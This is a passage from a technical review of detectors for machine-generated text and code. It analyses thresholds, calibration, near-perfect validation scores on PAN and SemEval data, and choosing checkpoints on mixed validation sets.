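| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.545 | 0.638 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 0.548 | 0.564 |

At the default threshold of 0.5, Gemma was the worst of the eight models and no better than guessing. At 1.0 it was the best of these five, and it came 10th of 81 in the competition. The tied scores were useful here because a threshold of 1.0 can flag only snippets whose score is exactly 1 after rounding.

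Changing the threshold does not change the order of the scores, so Gemma's AUROC was the same in both cases. Its problem at 0.5 was largely poor calibration. A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9, for example, are machine-generated. Gemma evidently gave many human snippets scores above 0.5 but below 1. Its ranking was therefore better than a macro F1 of 0.480 suggests, though 0.698 at one threshold does not show how good the ranking was overall.

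The low share of machine-generated snippets probably made the default threshold look even worse. Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues (2026), in *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, report a recall of 0.879 and a precision of 0.221 on unseen languages and domains. These figures imply that their detector wrongly flagged about 3.1 human snippets for every machine snippet in that data, so at most 24% of the snippets were machine-generated. The share was 52% in the training data and 50% in Skurla and colleagues' validation set.

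Suppose a detector catches 97% of machine-generated snippets and flags 65% of human ones at a threshold of 0.5, but catches 70% and flags 22% at a threshold of 1.0. If 22% of the snippets are machine-generated, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 increases macro F1 from 0.48 to 0.70, close to Gemma's figures. On a balanced set, macro F1 increases only from 0.62 to 0.74. A balanced validation set can therefore understate how much a bad threshold lowers macro F1 when most snippets are human-written.

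A fixed threshold can also distort comparisons between models when the share of positive cases changes. In a medical example from *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026), that share rose from 21% in training to 50% in testing, and a new method appeared to raise F1 by 0.089 at a threshold of 0.5. The advantage disappeared once the researchers let the baseline use a better threshold too.

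Skurla and colleagues tried a threshold of 1.0 because it had helped in an earlier competition, and report the comparison only for the test set. The comparison therefore shows that a much better threshold existed, but not that they would have found it using their validation set.

Ispas and Nisioi (2026), in *Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, chose a threshold without the test labels. They trained on two of the three languages at a time and found the threshold with the best macro F1 on the language left out. They found another on 1,000 training snippets that a simple classifier had misclassified, and averaged the two. They also set separate thresholds for individual languages. Their detector, which used the much smaller CodeBERT, scored 0.737 and came sixth. It also differed in its training and in how it handled long snippets, and they did not measure how much the thresholds contributed.

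### One threshold on several sources

A threshold that works on one source can fail on another. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* reports balanced accuracies of 98.3% and 99.5% for two plain detectors, based on BERT and RoBERTa, on ordinary questions and answers from HC3 Plus. With the same thresholds, these fell to averages of 79.6% and 77.9% across M4's sources. The RoBERTa detector flagged 52% of the human texts from Wikipedia and none of those from arXiv, a collection of scientific papers, so an average FPR would describe neither source.

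Zero-shot detectors have this problem as well. Tang and colleagues set each of their eight detectors to an FPR of at most 5% on one dataset, GEN, and kept that threshold for two other datasets. On DetectRL-X, FPRs ranged from 3.9% to 30.2%. Binoculars had the highest FPR and detected 57% of the machine texts. With its threshold reset to give an FPR of at most 5% on DetectRL-X, it detected only 9%. A user who kept the old threshold would detect more machine texts but also wrongly flag six times the expected share of human texts.

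Tang and colleagues' own detector, CPD, measures how much the earlier text helps a language model predict each token. Its FPR on DetectRL-X was 7.0%. The same threshold gave FPRs from 4.6% for Chinese to 11.8% for Spanish across the dataset's eight languages. TPRs varied far more, from 21% for Russian to 79% for French, so a stable FPR does not imply a stable TPR.

Choosing a very high threshold does not work for every detector, because detectors' scores are not on a common scale. *Who Writes What* (2025) gives FPRs for several older detectors on the RAID benchmark. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 cut GLTR's FPR from 99.3% to 0.05%, but LLMDet's fell only from 96% to 75%.

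*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) gives a bound on how far both error rates can rise when the texts change after the threshold is set. Like Kouw and Loog's bound, it is of little use without texts from the new source. A mixed set supplies texts from several possible sources, so an evaluator can fix the threshold first and then report the FPR for each source. An evaluator who chooses the threshold on the mixture itself should use one part to choose it and another to measure the FPR. Half of MIX2k has only 500 human texts, and 25 false positives among them give an FPR of 5%, with a 95% interval for the FPR from about 3.3% to 7.3%.

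### What calibration can fix

Calibrating a detector usually means fitting an increasing function to labelled texts that turns the detector's scores into probabilities. A strictly increasing function keeps the order of the scores, so the AUROC and the TPR at a fixed FPR don't change. Such a function can correct a bad default threshold, as in Gemma's case, but not scores that mean different things in different sources. In the example with sources A and B, a machine text scores 0.4 and a human text scores 0.6, and no increasing function can reverse their order. Reversing them would take a separate adjustment for each source.

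*Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean adjusting the scores that zero-shot detectors give to individual tokens before combining them. The paper finds that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and that scores near the start of a text are unstable, so its method smooths each token's score towards those of its neighbours, with less smoothing near the start. This can improve the ranking of texts, which ordinary calibration cannot do, but it does not make a score of 0.9 mean a 90% chance that a machine wrote the text.

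Even well-calibrated probabilities, like precision, depend on the share of machine texts in the data. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a balanced mixture and gives a text a score of 0.9, which means odds of 9 to 1 that a machine wrote it. On a platform where 5% of texts are machine-generated, there are 19 human texts for every machine text, so the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%, even if the human and machine texts are otherwise just like those in the mixture.

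## Is a near-perfect score itself a sign of overfitting?

For PAN's 2025 detection competition, Macko fine-tuned five language models on its training texts. All five scored almost perfectly on the validation texts, which he took as a possible sign of overfitting to in-distribution data. The same detectors then did badly on MIX2k. His suspicion was right about these detectors, but that doesn't show that their near-perfect scores were good evidence of overfitting.

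### The competition's data

Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, took their human texts from 19th-century English novels, US news articles from 2021, and two collections of essays that volunteers had written for research on authorship. For the novels and essays, GPT-4o summarised each text in bullet points, and 14 generators wrote new texts from the summaries. The organisers told the generators to imitate the style of the original, hoping this would make detection harder.

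| Source | Training: human | Training: machine | Validation: human | Validation: machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 7,300 | 7,397 | 928 | 909 |
| Essays (Brennan–Greenstadt) | 490 | 1,958 | 69 | 280 |
| Essays (Riddell–Juola) | 441 | 1,772 | 63 | 253 |
| News | 870 | 3,479 | 217 | 870 |
| All | 9,101 | 14,606 | 1,277 | 2,312 |

A text's source barely predicts its label. Calling every novel passage human and everything else machine-generated would be right for 64.9% of the validation texts, compared with 64.4% for calling everything machine-generated. But the validation texts closely resemble the training texts in other ways. The organisers held back only two generators, o1 and o1-mini, both for the final test. They also cut each of 927 novels into up to ten passages and divided the passages among training, validation and test. They do not mention keeping a novel's passages together.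 If they split the passages at random, nearly every validation passage came from a novel that also had passages in the training set.

The novels may also have made the task easier than the organisers intended. The human passages are 19th-century prose and the machine passages are modern imitations, so a detector could do well by telling period prose from imitations of it. That skill would help little with tweets or encyclopaedia articles.

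### Five detectors on two sets of texts

Each score below is the mean of PAN's five metrics: AUROC, one minus the Brier score, accuracy (with partial credit for refusing to answer), F1, and a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. The error counts follow from Macko's figures.

| Detector | Validation mean | Validation errors (of 3,589) | MIX2k mean | Machine texts caught (of 1,000) | Human texts flagged (of 1,000) |
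|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.9996 | 2 | 0.538 | 235 | 51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.9996 | 2 | 0.497 | 175 | 31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.9994 | 3 | 0.632 | 437 | 141 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9991 | 4 | 0.514 | 231 | 89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.9981 | 7 | 0.588 | 310 | 64 |

Each error in 3,589 texts lowers accuracy by 0.00028, so an accuracy of 0.9994 means two errors and 0.9980 means seven. The whole validation ranking therefore depends on two to seven errors per detector. Even the largest gap, seven errors against two, could easily be chance. An exact paired test gives a p-value between 0.06 and 0.18, depending on how many errors the two detectors share.

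The MIX2k counts take a little algebra. For each of the five detectors, the AUROC, the accuracy and one minus the Brier score on MIX2k are identical to four decimal places. This is what happens on a balanced set when every score is 0 or 1. Let $t$ be the number of machine texts caught and $f$ the number of human texts flagged, each out of 1,000. Accuracy $A$ and the F1 score $F$ are then

$$A=\frac{t+1000-f}{2000},\qquad F=\frac{2t}{t+f+1000}$$

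Solving the first equation for $f$ and substituting it into the second gives

$$t=\frac{1000\,F\,(1-A)}{1-F},\qquad f=t+1000-2000A$$

For Qwen3-8B, $A=0.5720$ and $F=0.2902$, so $t=175$ and $f=31$. These counts give a precision-weighted F1 of 0.4797, which matches the figure Macko reports. The counts for the other detectors also match their reported F1 scores.

The detectors mostly failed by missing machine text. Half of the 2,000 texts in MIX2k are machine-generated, but Qwen3-8B flagged only 206 texts in total. Shen and colleagues' detector and MAGE's Longformer made the opposite error, wrongly flagging most human texts from new subjects. The PAN detectors may have missed machine text because they had learned to recognise recent chatbots writing essays and fiction, while much of the machine text in MIX2k comes from older generators writing other kinds of text.

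False positives increased too. On the validation set, the four larger detectors flagged no human texts, so their false positive rate there is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. On MIX2k, they flagged between 3.1% and 14.1% of the human texts.

### How much of the difference is the threshold?

Qwen3-8B tied for first place on the validation set and came last of the five on MIX2k, while Gemma-2-2B went from last to second. The MIX2k ranking should be read with caution, because PAN's mean penalises detectors that rarely flag anything. A program that labelled all 2,000 texts machine-generated would have a mean of 0.544, higher than three of the five detectors. By accuracy alone, Qwen3-8B (57.2%) was practically tied with Qwen3-4B (57.1%) rather than last.

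Even the gap between the best and the worst detector may be partly due to their thresholds. Suppose the scores for human and machine texts follow two normal curves of equal width, a standard simplification. If Qwen3-8B's threshold were lowered until it flagged 141 human texts, as Qwen3-14B did, it would catch about 443 machine texts, compared with Qwen3-14B's 437. The two detectors would then be about equally good at separating human from machine text. But if Qwen3-8B's scores carried no information beyond its verdicts, the same change would bring it to only about 269. We can't tell from the published figures which estimate is closer to the truth. The normal curves don't fit every detector, since for Binoculars they imply an AUROC of about 0.75 on MIX2k, and the actual figure was 0.637.

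The final system, mdok, has the same ambiguity. Macko chose Qwen3-14B because it did best on MIX2k, then trained it again with the validation texts added to the training data and some of the machine texts altered to resemble attempts at evasion. He kept the checkpoint that did best on MIX2k. It caught 609 machine texts, 172 more than the first Qwen3-14B detector, and flagged 210 human texts, 69 more than the first, for a mean of 0.696. Under the normal-curve assumption, lowering the first detector's threshold until it flagged 69 more human texts would have caught about 107 more machine texts. Flagging extra texts at random would have caught 45 more. Some of the gain is probably a real improvement in ranking, but the threshold could account for more than half of it.

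Neither of mdok's two scores comes from an independent test. It trained on the validation texts, where its mean was 0.998, and its checkpoint was chosen using MIX2k. Yet it made eight errors on the validation texts, more than any of the five detectors that had not trained on them. The final system had therefore not simply memorised its training texts, though this does not explain what limited those five on MIX2k.

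### What word counts could do

PAN's linear baseline, which uses weighted counts of words and short word sequences, had a mean score of 0.978 on the validation set but 0.582 on MIX2k. On MIX2k it correctly flagged 631 machine texts but also flagged 531 human ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.534, where random guessing would give 0.5.

The baseline's validation score shows that much of the split is easy, since a detector can get about 97% of these verdicts right using only the frequencies of some words and phrases. The figure may be slightly inflated, because Bevendorff and colleagues say the baseline's word sequences came from the validation set. But the baseline also had a mean score of 0.922 on the official test, so word counts worked on new texts from these sources too.

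Binoculars had a mean of only 0.877 on the validation set, yet its accuracy on MIX2k was 64.4%, higher than that of four of the five near-perfect detectors. A modest validation score is not always a good sign, however. The third baseline, which compares texts by how well they compress together, had a mean of 0.786 on the validation set and 0.478 on MIX2k, with an AUROC slightly below chance.

### The official test

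PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) ranks mdok first on the official test, with a mean of 0.989, and another team, Advacheck, fifth, with 0.924. These scores are corrected. Macko's published notebook gives the earlier ones, 0.899 for mdok, also in first place, and 0.863 for Advacheck, in tenth. Bevendorff and colleagues found that an error in calculating the scores on one part of the test had lowered every team's result.

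The affected subset came from ELOQUENT, a partner competition whose entrants try to produce machine text that detectors miss. It has only 22 human and 285 machine texts, but the official score is a plain average over 11 subsets, so this one counts as much as the largest. The organisers do not describe the error, but the size of the score changes suggests that somebody had swapped the subset's human and machine labels. A swap turns an accuracy of $a$ into $1-a$, so undoing it raises the average accuracy by $(2a-1)/11$. Mdok's average rose by 0.088, which gives $a=0.98$, and Advacheck's rose by 0.043, which gives $a=0.74$. These values agree with the organisers' remark that most systems scored between 0.7 and 0.8 on this subset and that mdok did far better.

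| System | Validation mean | Official test mean | MIX2k mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| mdok | 0.998 (trained on these texts) | 0.989 | 0.696 (checkpoint chosen on these texts) |
| Advacheck | 0.995 | 0.924 | – |
| Word counts | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.582 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.863 | 0.643 |
| Compression | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.478 |

*Team Advacheck at PAN* (Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy, 2025) gives its validation mean as 99.95% in the text but 0.995 in the results table, and the table's figure is used here. Its detector's validation accuracy of 0.996 means between 13 and 16 errors. The word-count baseline made 93 errors on the same texts, about six times as many. On the official test, which used new texts, fitting the validation texts could not help either system, and their accuracies were almost equal, at 0.898 and 0.897.

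Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Unibuc*, report an F1 of about 99.4% in their own experiments, but their score also fell on the official test, to 90.5%.

Nobody could have trained on the official test texts or used them to choose a checkpoint, so Mdok's score on them is uncontaminated. Mdok's results show that a detector can score very high on the competition's validation texts and on new texts from mostly the same sources, yet get three in ten wrong on MIX2k. The official test included texts from two new generators and many altered texts, but it drew on the same kinds of novels, essays and news. Mdok missed 42% of the machine texts that a paraphrasing program had rewritten, though the other alterations had no effect on it.

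Macko did not enter his five original detectors in the official test, so his results can't show whether mdok did well because of the larger model, the extra training texts, the altered texts or the choice of checkpoint.

### Results from PAN 2026

*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) describes a system that combines a fine-tuned DeBERTa with two simpler classifiers, one based on style measures and the other on counts of words and characters. The same configuration scored 0.979 on the 2025 test and 0.891 on the 2026 test, where it came seventh. A developer who had only the 2025 test would have overestimated how well the system would do on the 2026 test.

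Thorat (2026, *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*) came second with a mean of 0.974. The organisers had released no new validation set, so he tested on a dozen other collections. He fine-tuned two large pretrained models, ModernBERT and DeBERTa, on the same 1.17 million texts, which he had selected from three datasets. On the 2026 test, ModernBERT had a mean of 0.960 and DeBERTa only 0.882. Recalibrating ModernBERT with the help of three tiny detectors raised its mean to 0.974.

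He had prepared a mixture of 13 collections for the recalibration, but did not recalibrate DeBERTa because it already did well on that mixture. A high score on varied data can therefore also fail to reveal a weakness, at least when some collections overlap with the training data, as several did here.

ModernBERT had a nearly perfect mean of 0.9965 on test texts from MAGA-Bench, one of its three training datasets, and still did well on the 2026 test. Its MAGA-Bench mean was slightly lower than the validation mean of any of Macko's detectors.

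### Why the ceiling is weak evidence

Call a detector brittle if it loses a lot of accuracy on the new texts somebody wants to use it on, and robust if it doesn't. Let $C$ be the event that its held-out score is above 99%. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a detector with such a score is brittle:

$$\frac{P(\text{brittle}\mid C)}{P(\text{robust}\mid C)}=\frac{P(C\mid \text{brittle})}{P(C\mid \text{robust})}\times\frac{P(\text{brittle})}{P(\text{robust})}$$

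The score affects the result only through the likelihood ratio, the first fraction on the right. On an easy split, a brittle detector will almost always score above 99% because its shortcuts work there, but a robust detector will usually do so too because the texts are easy. If those probabilities are 95% and 90% respectively, the likelihood ratio is 1.06, and someone who thought brittleness 50% likely before seeing the score should now think it 51% likely.

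Macko's suspicion was still reasonable, because most fine-tuned detectors do much worse on text from elsewhere. If nine in ten do, a given detector has a 90% chance of failing on MIX2k before we consider its validation score. A near-perfect score, with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, raises that chance to only 90.5%. Because this evidence was weak, Macko was also right to test the detectors on other data.

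A near-perfect score would be strong evidence of overfitting if a robust detector could not have reached it. Suppose that a tenth of the texts in a dataset are one-line replies such as "Thanks, see you then", which people and models write in the same words. No detector that relies on the wording can get more than about half of these right, so its accuracy can't exceed about 95%. A detector that scores 99% must be using something else, such as formatting, or texts that leaked from the training set. If 30% of brittle detectors reach 99% on such data and only 1% of robust ones do, the likelihood ratio is 30. The same reasoning applies when some labels are known to be wrong. To use it, a developer needs an independent estimate of how well a robust detector could do, and the PAN data don't include one.

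Thorat's results offer some support for treating near-perfect scores as suspicious. He trained a small version of BERT separately on a sample of each of five datasets, then tested each resulting detector on all five. The table gives the AUROCs, and the last column is each detector's average over the four datasets it was not trained on.

| Trained on | AUROC on its own dataset | Average AUROC on the other four |
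|---|---|---|
| DACTYL | 0.942 | 0.892 |
| LLMTrace | 0.963 | 0.905 |
| DetectRL | 0.984 | 0.762 |
| MAGA-Bench | 0.991 | 0.871 |
| Personagen and Stack Exchange | 0.9999 | 0.790 |

The two detectors with the lowest scores on their own data did best elsewhere. Five detectors are too few to establish a trend, and the averages cover different test sets, but the last row has a clear explanation. Personagen contains only machine texts, so Thorat paired it with human posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A text's source therefore reveals its label, as it does in the one-class components of MIX.

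Yet the four detectors that had never trained on this pair also had AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.998 on it. A near-perfect score on this pair therefore shows mainly that the two sources are easy to tell apart. It doesn't show whether a detector learned to recognise Stack Exchange or learned something more general, because either kind of detector would score almost the same.

Validation scores can be more informative when they are well below the maximum. In another PAN 2026 task, which asked whether a model's reasoning was safe, Condrey compared four methods whose validation F1 ranged from 0.502 to 0.834. In his table, the best method on the validation data came second on the test, with 0.448, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of about +0.84. This contradicts his text, which says that the best method on the validation data was the worst on the test and that the two sets of scores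 were inversely related. All four methods did much worse on the test, but the validation scores still gave a rough idea of their order. Because the comparison covers only four methods and a task other than detecting machine text, it only illustrates that a large drop in scores doesn't necessarily upset the ranking when the methods differ by more than a handful of errors.

### Better warning signs

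A high score from a very simple model is more informative than one from a large model, though it is evidence about the dataset. Thorat found that a model with 4 million parameters, about a thirtieth of the size of the smaller RoBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.967 on the RAID benchmark and 0.99 on the first version of his own DACTYL dataset. He suspects that it relied on superficial features. That is plausible, but real differences between human and machine writing can be simple too, and a large detector trained on the same data may have learned more than the small one. The simple model's score is most useful when a developer also tests the model on data from elsewhere. PAN's word-count model had an AUROC of 0.996 on the validation set and 0.534 on MIX2k, so the words that separated the classes in one set were almost useless in the other.

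Saturation on a detector's own data means little, because training keeps raising the detector's confidence on texts it already classifies correctly. Saturation on text from elsewhere is more worrying. Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate on MIX2k than the word-count baseline (57.2% against 55.0%), but its Brier score was much worse (0.428 against 0.318) because it made every error with full confidence. The extreme scores may partly reflect how Macko exported them. PAN accepts plain zeros and ones, and mdok's official results imply that the submitted system gave at least some scores in between. Saturation alone also doesn't prove overfitting, since a detector that classified every new text correctly could be just as confident.

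A change of ranking on outside data is a sign of trouble only if the original ranking meant something. The order of Macko's five detectors on the validation set was mostly chance, so it would probably differ from their order on MIX2k even if none of them had learned a shortcut. The size of the drop in accuracy is better evidence. Each detector made at most seven errors on the 3,589 validation texts, but at least 704 on the 2,000 texts in MIX2k.

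In the official test, Bevendorff and colleagues found that the three most effective ways of altering machine texts worked better against the ten best systems than against all systems taken together, which they read as a hint of overfitting. If a detector led because it relied on fine details of the training texts, its score would fall further when those details changed. But the altered texts came from different sources, and the organisers warn that the comparison between alterations may not be fully fair.

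If a detector uses measurable features, a developer can check how often those features occur in new text. Condrey did this after a PAN 2026 task in which detectors had to determine whether a person or a model had written a worked solution. The training texts were all mathematics, while 84% of the test texts were about other subjects. A marker for the final answer appeared in 93.6% of the training texts and in none of the test texts. His first classifier had a macro F1 of 0.97 on the validation data and 0.69 on the test data.

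He then removed five such features and added seven measures of vocabulary, such as the share of words used only once. The validation score became 0.886, while the test score stayed at 0.690. His figures imply that without the vocabulary measures, the validation score would have been 0.714 and the test score 0.681. Validation scores therefore ranged from 0.71 to 0.97 while scores on new text barely changed. The check needs no labels, but it can only rule features out. The vocabulary measures had values for every test text, yet they added only 0.009 to the test score.

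Disagreement between detectors is another sign that a developer can check without labels, even when nobody can list the features the models use. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B made five errors between them on the validation set, so they disagreed on at most 5 of 3,589 texts, or 0.14%. On MIX2k, one flagged 206 texts and the other 578, so they disagreed on at least 372 of 2,000, or 18.6%, and at least one of them was wrong on each of those texts. The middle term of the Ben-David bound maximises this change in disagreement over all pairs of classifiers, and the jump from 0.14% to 18.6% estimates the change directly for this one pair.

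Agreement between detectors is less reassuring, because detectors trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Qwen3-8B missed 825 of the 1,000 machine texts in MIX2k and Gemma-2-9B missed 765, so they must have missed at least 590 of the same texts. Comparing their verdicts would not have revealed those errors.

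## Does choosing a model on mixed data make it generalise better?

The warning signs in the last section can help a developer spot a detector that may fail on new text, but they don't improve it. Training produces many versions of a detector, called checkpoints, and some may work better on text from elsewhere than the one with the best held-out score. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on mixed data might help find one that does.

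### The procedure

1. Assign every source and generator to training, checkpoint selection or the final test, so that none serves two purposes.
2. Train the detector and save a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. Score each checkpoint on the mixed validation set, using a metric chosen in advance.
4. Keep the checkpoint with the best score.
5. Set its threshold, preferably on human texts that played no part in step 3.
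6. Run it once on the final test, and change nothing afterwards.

The metric in step 3 can change the result. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that when developers keep the checkpoint with the best validation score, the metric in effect determines which model they get. Skurla and colleagues used macro F1 to select their detectors of machine-generated code, but used the loss for two related tasks with more than two classes. AUROC is safer than macro F1 at a threshold of 0.5, because macro F1 can lead developers to reject a checkpoint whose only fault is a bad threshold, which step 5 would correct.

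How much can step 4 gain? Suppose there are $n$ independent checkpoints, and their validation scores and their accuracies on the target texts follow a joint normal distribution. Keeping the one with the best validation score then raises the expected target accuracy, compared with picking a checkpoint at random, by

$$c_n\,\rho\,\tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of target accuracy between checkpoints, and $\rho$ is the correlation between validation score and target accuracy. The factor $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 checkpoints and 2.25 for 50. With 50 checkpoints and a $\tau$ of 3 points, the gain is 4.7 points if $\rho$ is 0.7 and zero if $\rho$ is 0. If $\rho$ is −0.3, choosing the best-scoring checkpoint loses 2 points.

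A mixed set is better than a held-out split for choosing a model if models' scores on it correlate more strongly with their accuracy on the target texts. The scores don't have to match that accuracy, so the mixed set can be much harder or easier than the target texts.

### The 2025 experiment

Macko and colleagues built MIX2k for this purpose. Their training data combined three collections:

- MultiSocial, with 290,618 human and 290,618 machine posts from social media.
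- The third version of MULTITuDE, with 136,577 human and 143,527 machine news articles.
- 120,090 machine-written news articles altered to evade detection, by paraphrasing with ChatGPT, by translation into another language and back, or by an automated attack on detectors.

They had added human texts to the first two collections to balance the classes. After removing duplicates, they repeated some human texts to make up the remaining difference. They then fine-tuned five models, from the small mDeBERTa to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B, and used MIX2k to choose the checkpoints. They also trained a baseline mDeBERTa on the original training texts of MultiSocial and MULTITuDE, without the added human texts or the altered articles.

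Two of the four test sets, one of news and one of social media posts, came from the same collections as the training data. The others were the full MIX and the multilingual test set from SemEval-2024 Task 8, an earlier detection competition. The SemEval set has 42,378 texts in four languages. The table gives the AUROC on all four sets and the FPR on MIX and the SemEval set. For the FPR, Macko and colleagues used a single threshold per detector, which they chose to maximise the average macro F1 over all four sets.

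| Detector | News | Social media | MIX | SemEval | FPR on MIX | FPR on SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, baseline | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.550 | 0.831 | 40.2% | 37.5% |
| mDeBERTa, new procedure | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 29.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.979 | 0.958 | 0.650 | 0.843 | 37.4% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.759 | 0.939 | 35.3% | 3.8% |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.817 | 0.892 | 30.5% | 17.0% |
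| Gemma-2-9B | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.945 | 22.2% | 8.8% |

Macko and colleagues report that their procedure improved mDeBERTa's AUROC on MIX by 21%. That is a relative gain; in absolute terms, AUROC rose 11.7 points, from 0.550, which is barely better than chance, to 0.667. But at 5% FPR, the new version caught only 5.0% of the machine texts, the same as random scores would, while Gemma caught 52%.

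On SemEval, the FPR fell from 37.5% to 13.3%, but the share of machine texts that the detector missed rose from 7.6% to 25.6%. The new version wrongly flagged about 4,900 fewer human texts than the baseline and missed about 4,000 more machine texts, so it mostly exchanged one kind of error for the other. These rates are also optimistic estimates of how the detector would perform in use, because the thresholds were tuned on the test texts. Even with this tuning, Gemma flagged more than a fifth of the human texts in MIX.

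The new procedure made mDeBERTa worse on familiar text, lowering its TPR at 5% FPR on social media posts from 88.6% to 77.5%. The largest losses were in two languages for which MultiSocial has few training texts. AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.838 on Irish posts and from 0.869 to 0.773 on Scottish Gaelic posts. Because these languages are also a modest test of generalisation, the version meant to be more robust should have done better on them, not worse. MIX2k covers only seven languages, so choosing a model on it could reveal little about performance in the other training languages.

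### Did the choice of checkpoint cause the gain?

The new mDeBERTa differs from the baseline in several ways at once, with more human texts, balanced classes and altered machine articles in its training data. Macko and colleagues selected its checkpoint on MIX2k but don't say how they chose the baseline's. If they used MIX2k for both, selection explains none of the difference in performance.

Class balance alone probably explains little of the gain in AUROC. Machine texts outnumber human ones by about seven to one in the test splits of the two collections, and the original training data probably had a similar ratio. A detector trained on such data tends to give every text a higher score, which raises the FPR at a given threshold but mostly doesn't change the ranking of the texts, which determines AUROC. The gain more likely came from what the detector learned about human writing from the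 added human texts, from the altered articles, or from the choice of checkpoint.

SemEval is the better test of the procedure, since MIX2k and MIX come from the same 18 datasets. AUROC on SemEval rose 3.6 points, from 0.831 to 0.867. If none of the changes did harm, checkpoint selection contributed at most 3.6 points, and the other changes presumably account for some of that.

The choice of model mattered more than the procedure. With the same training and validation data, Gemma's AUROC on MIX was 22 points higher than mDeBERTa's. Macko and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights for Gemma, instead of the whole model, and they scored its checkpoints more often. They did not train a baseline version of Gemma, so the experiment can't show how much their procedure helped it.

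Later work by the same group has not settled the question. Macko changed the training data as well as the selection method when training mdok. Skurla and colleagues selected all their code detectors on outside data, without comparing them to detectors selected on held-out training data. A developer could make that comparison with a single training run by saving every checkpoint, choosing one by its held-out score and another by its MIX2k score, and testing both on SemEval. This would keep the training data the same, and repeating it with several random seeds would show whether any difference was more than luck.

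The published results contain some evidence about choosing between models, as opposed to checkpoints. The six detectors rank in almost the same order by AUROC on MIX as on SemEval, with only Yi and Qwen2-1.5B swapped. The rank correlation is 0.94, and a random order would agree at least this well less than 1% of the time. The rankings on news and social media posts correlate negatively with the ranking on SemEval, at −0.20 and −0.49. Someone choosing by the social media scores would have picked the baseline, which was the worst of the six on SemEval.

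That result supports mixed validation, but the full MIX has 100 times as many texts as MIX2k, so it ranks detectors more reliably. The six detectors also differ greatly in size and design, while checkpoints from a single run may differ much less.

### When held-out scores are enough

In many image tasks, a mixed set would add little to the choice of model. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on both familiar and new data. They plotted the accuracies on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, and for most pairs of datasets the results fell close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the line explained at least 99% of the variance on several other sets. Accuracy was usually lower on new data, but the models that did better on familiar images also did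 better on new ones.

Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every epoch of training, and the results stayed on the same line. Where this holds, a developer can choose the checkpoint with the best held-out score and expect it to be among the best on data from elsewhere.

One exception was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the new data come from a different hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The detectors trained on HC3 look more like this case, since their scores were nearly identical on HC3 but varied widely on ELI5.

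Even if detectors followed a straight line, near-perfect held-out scores would be a poor guide to their order along it. When detectors differ by only a few errors, as Macko's five did on the PAN data, chance can decide the order, which pushes $\rho$ in the formula above towards zero. A harder validation set leaves more room for scores to differ, even if it is no more similar to the target data than the held-out split is.

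Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the straight lines often result from pooling different kinds of new data. They searched widely used benchmarks for examples on which the usual relationship fails, and found subsets, sometimes more than half of the new data, on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse. A search can find some such examples by chance, but they report that the subsets also made sense as groups. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* describes chest X-ray models that were among the best at one hospital and the worst on up to 75% of patients at another.

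*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* offers a related explanation, that many benchmarks don't contain changes that make shortcuts harmful. Both criticisms also apply to mixed sets. A checkpoint can score higher on average on MIX2k while getting worse on many of its 18 datasets, and a detector that uses a shortcut won't lose points for it if the shortcut still works on the mixture.

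### When a better held-out score means worse results elsewhere

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, returned to Camelyon17 to see how accuracy changed during training. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pretrained networks with ten random seeds, for between one and ten epochs. For almost every network, the versions that were more accurate on familiar hospitals tended to be less accurate on the new one. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained to rely on different features from one another.

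They tested five more datasets and found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data were inversely related on four, to varying degrees. On two of them, a collection of scientific papers from different years and a collection of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, they marked the epoch with the best accuracy on familiar data and the epoch with the best accuracy on new data, and found a clear trade-off. They conclude that familiar data are unsuitable for deciding when to stop training in such cases.

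Earlier studies could miss this inverse relationship because of how they sampled models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the relationship disappeared. The points formed a vertical line because the models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on data from the new hospital.

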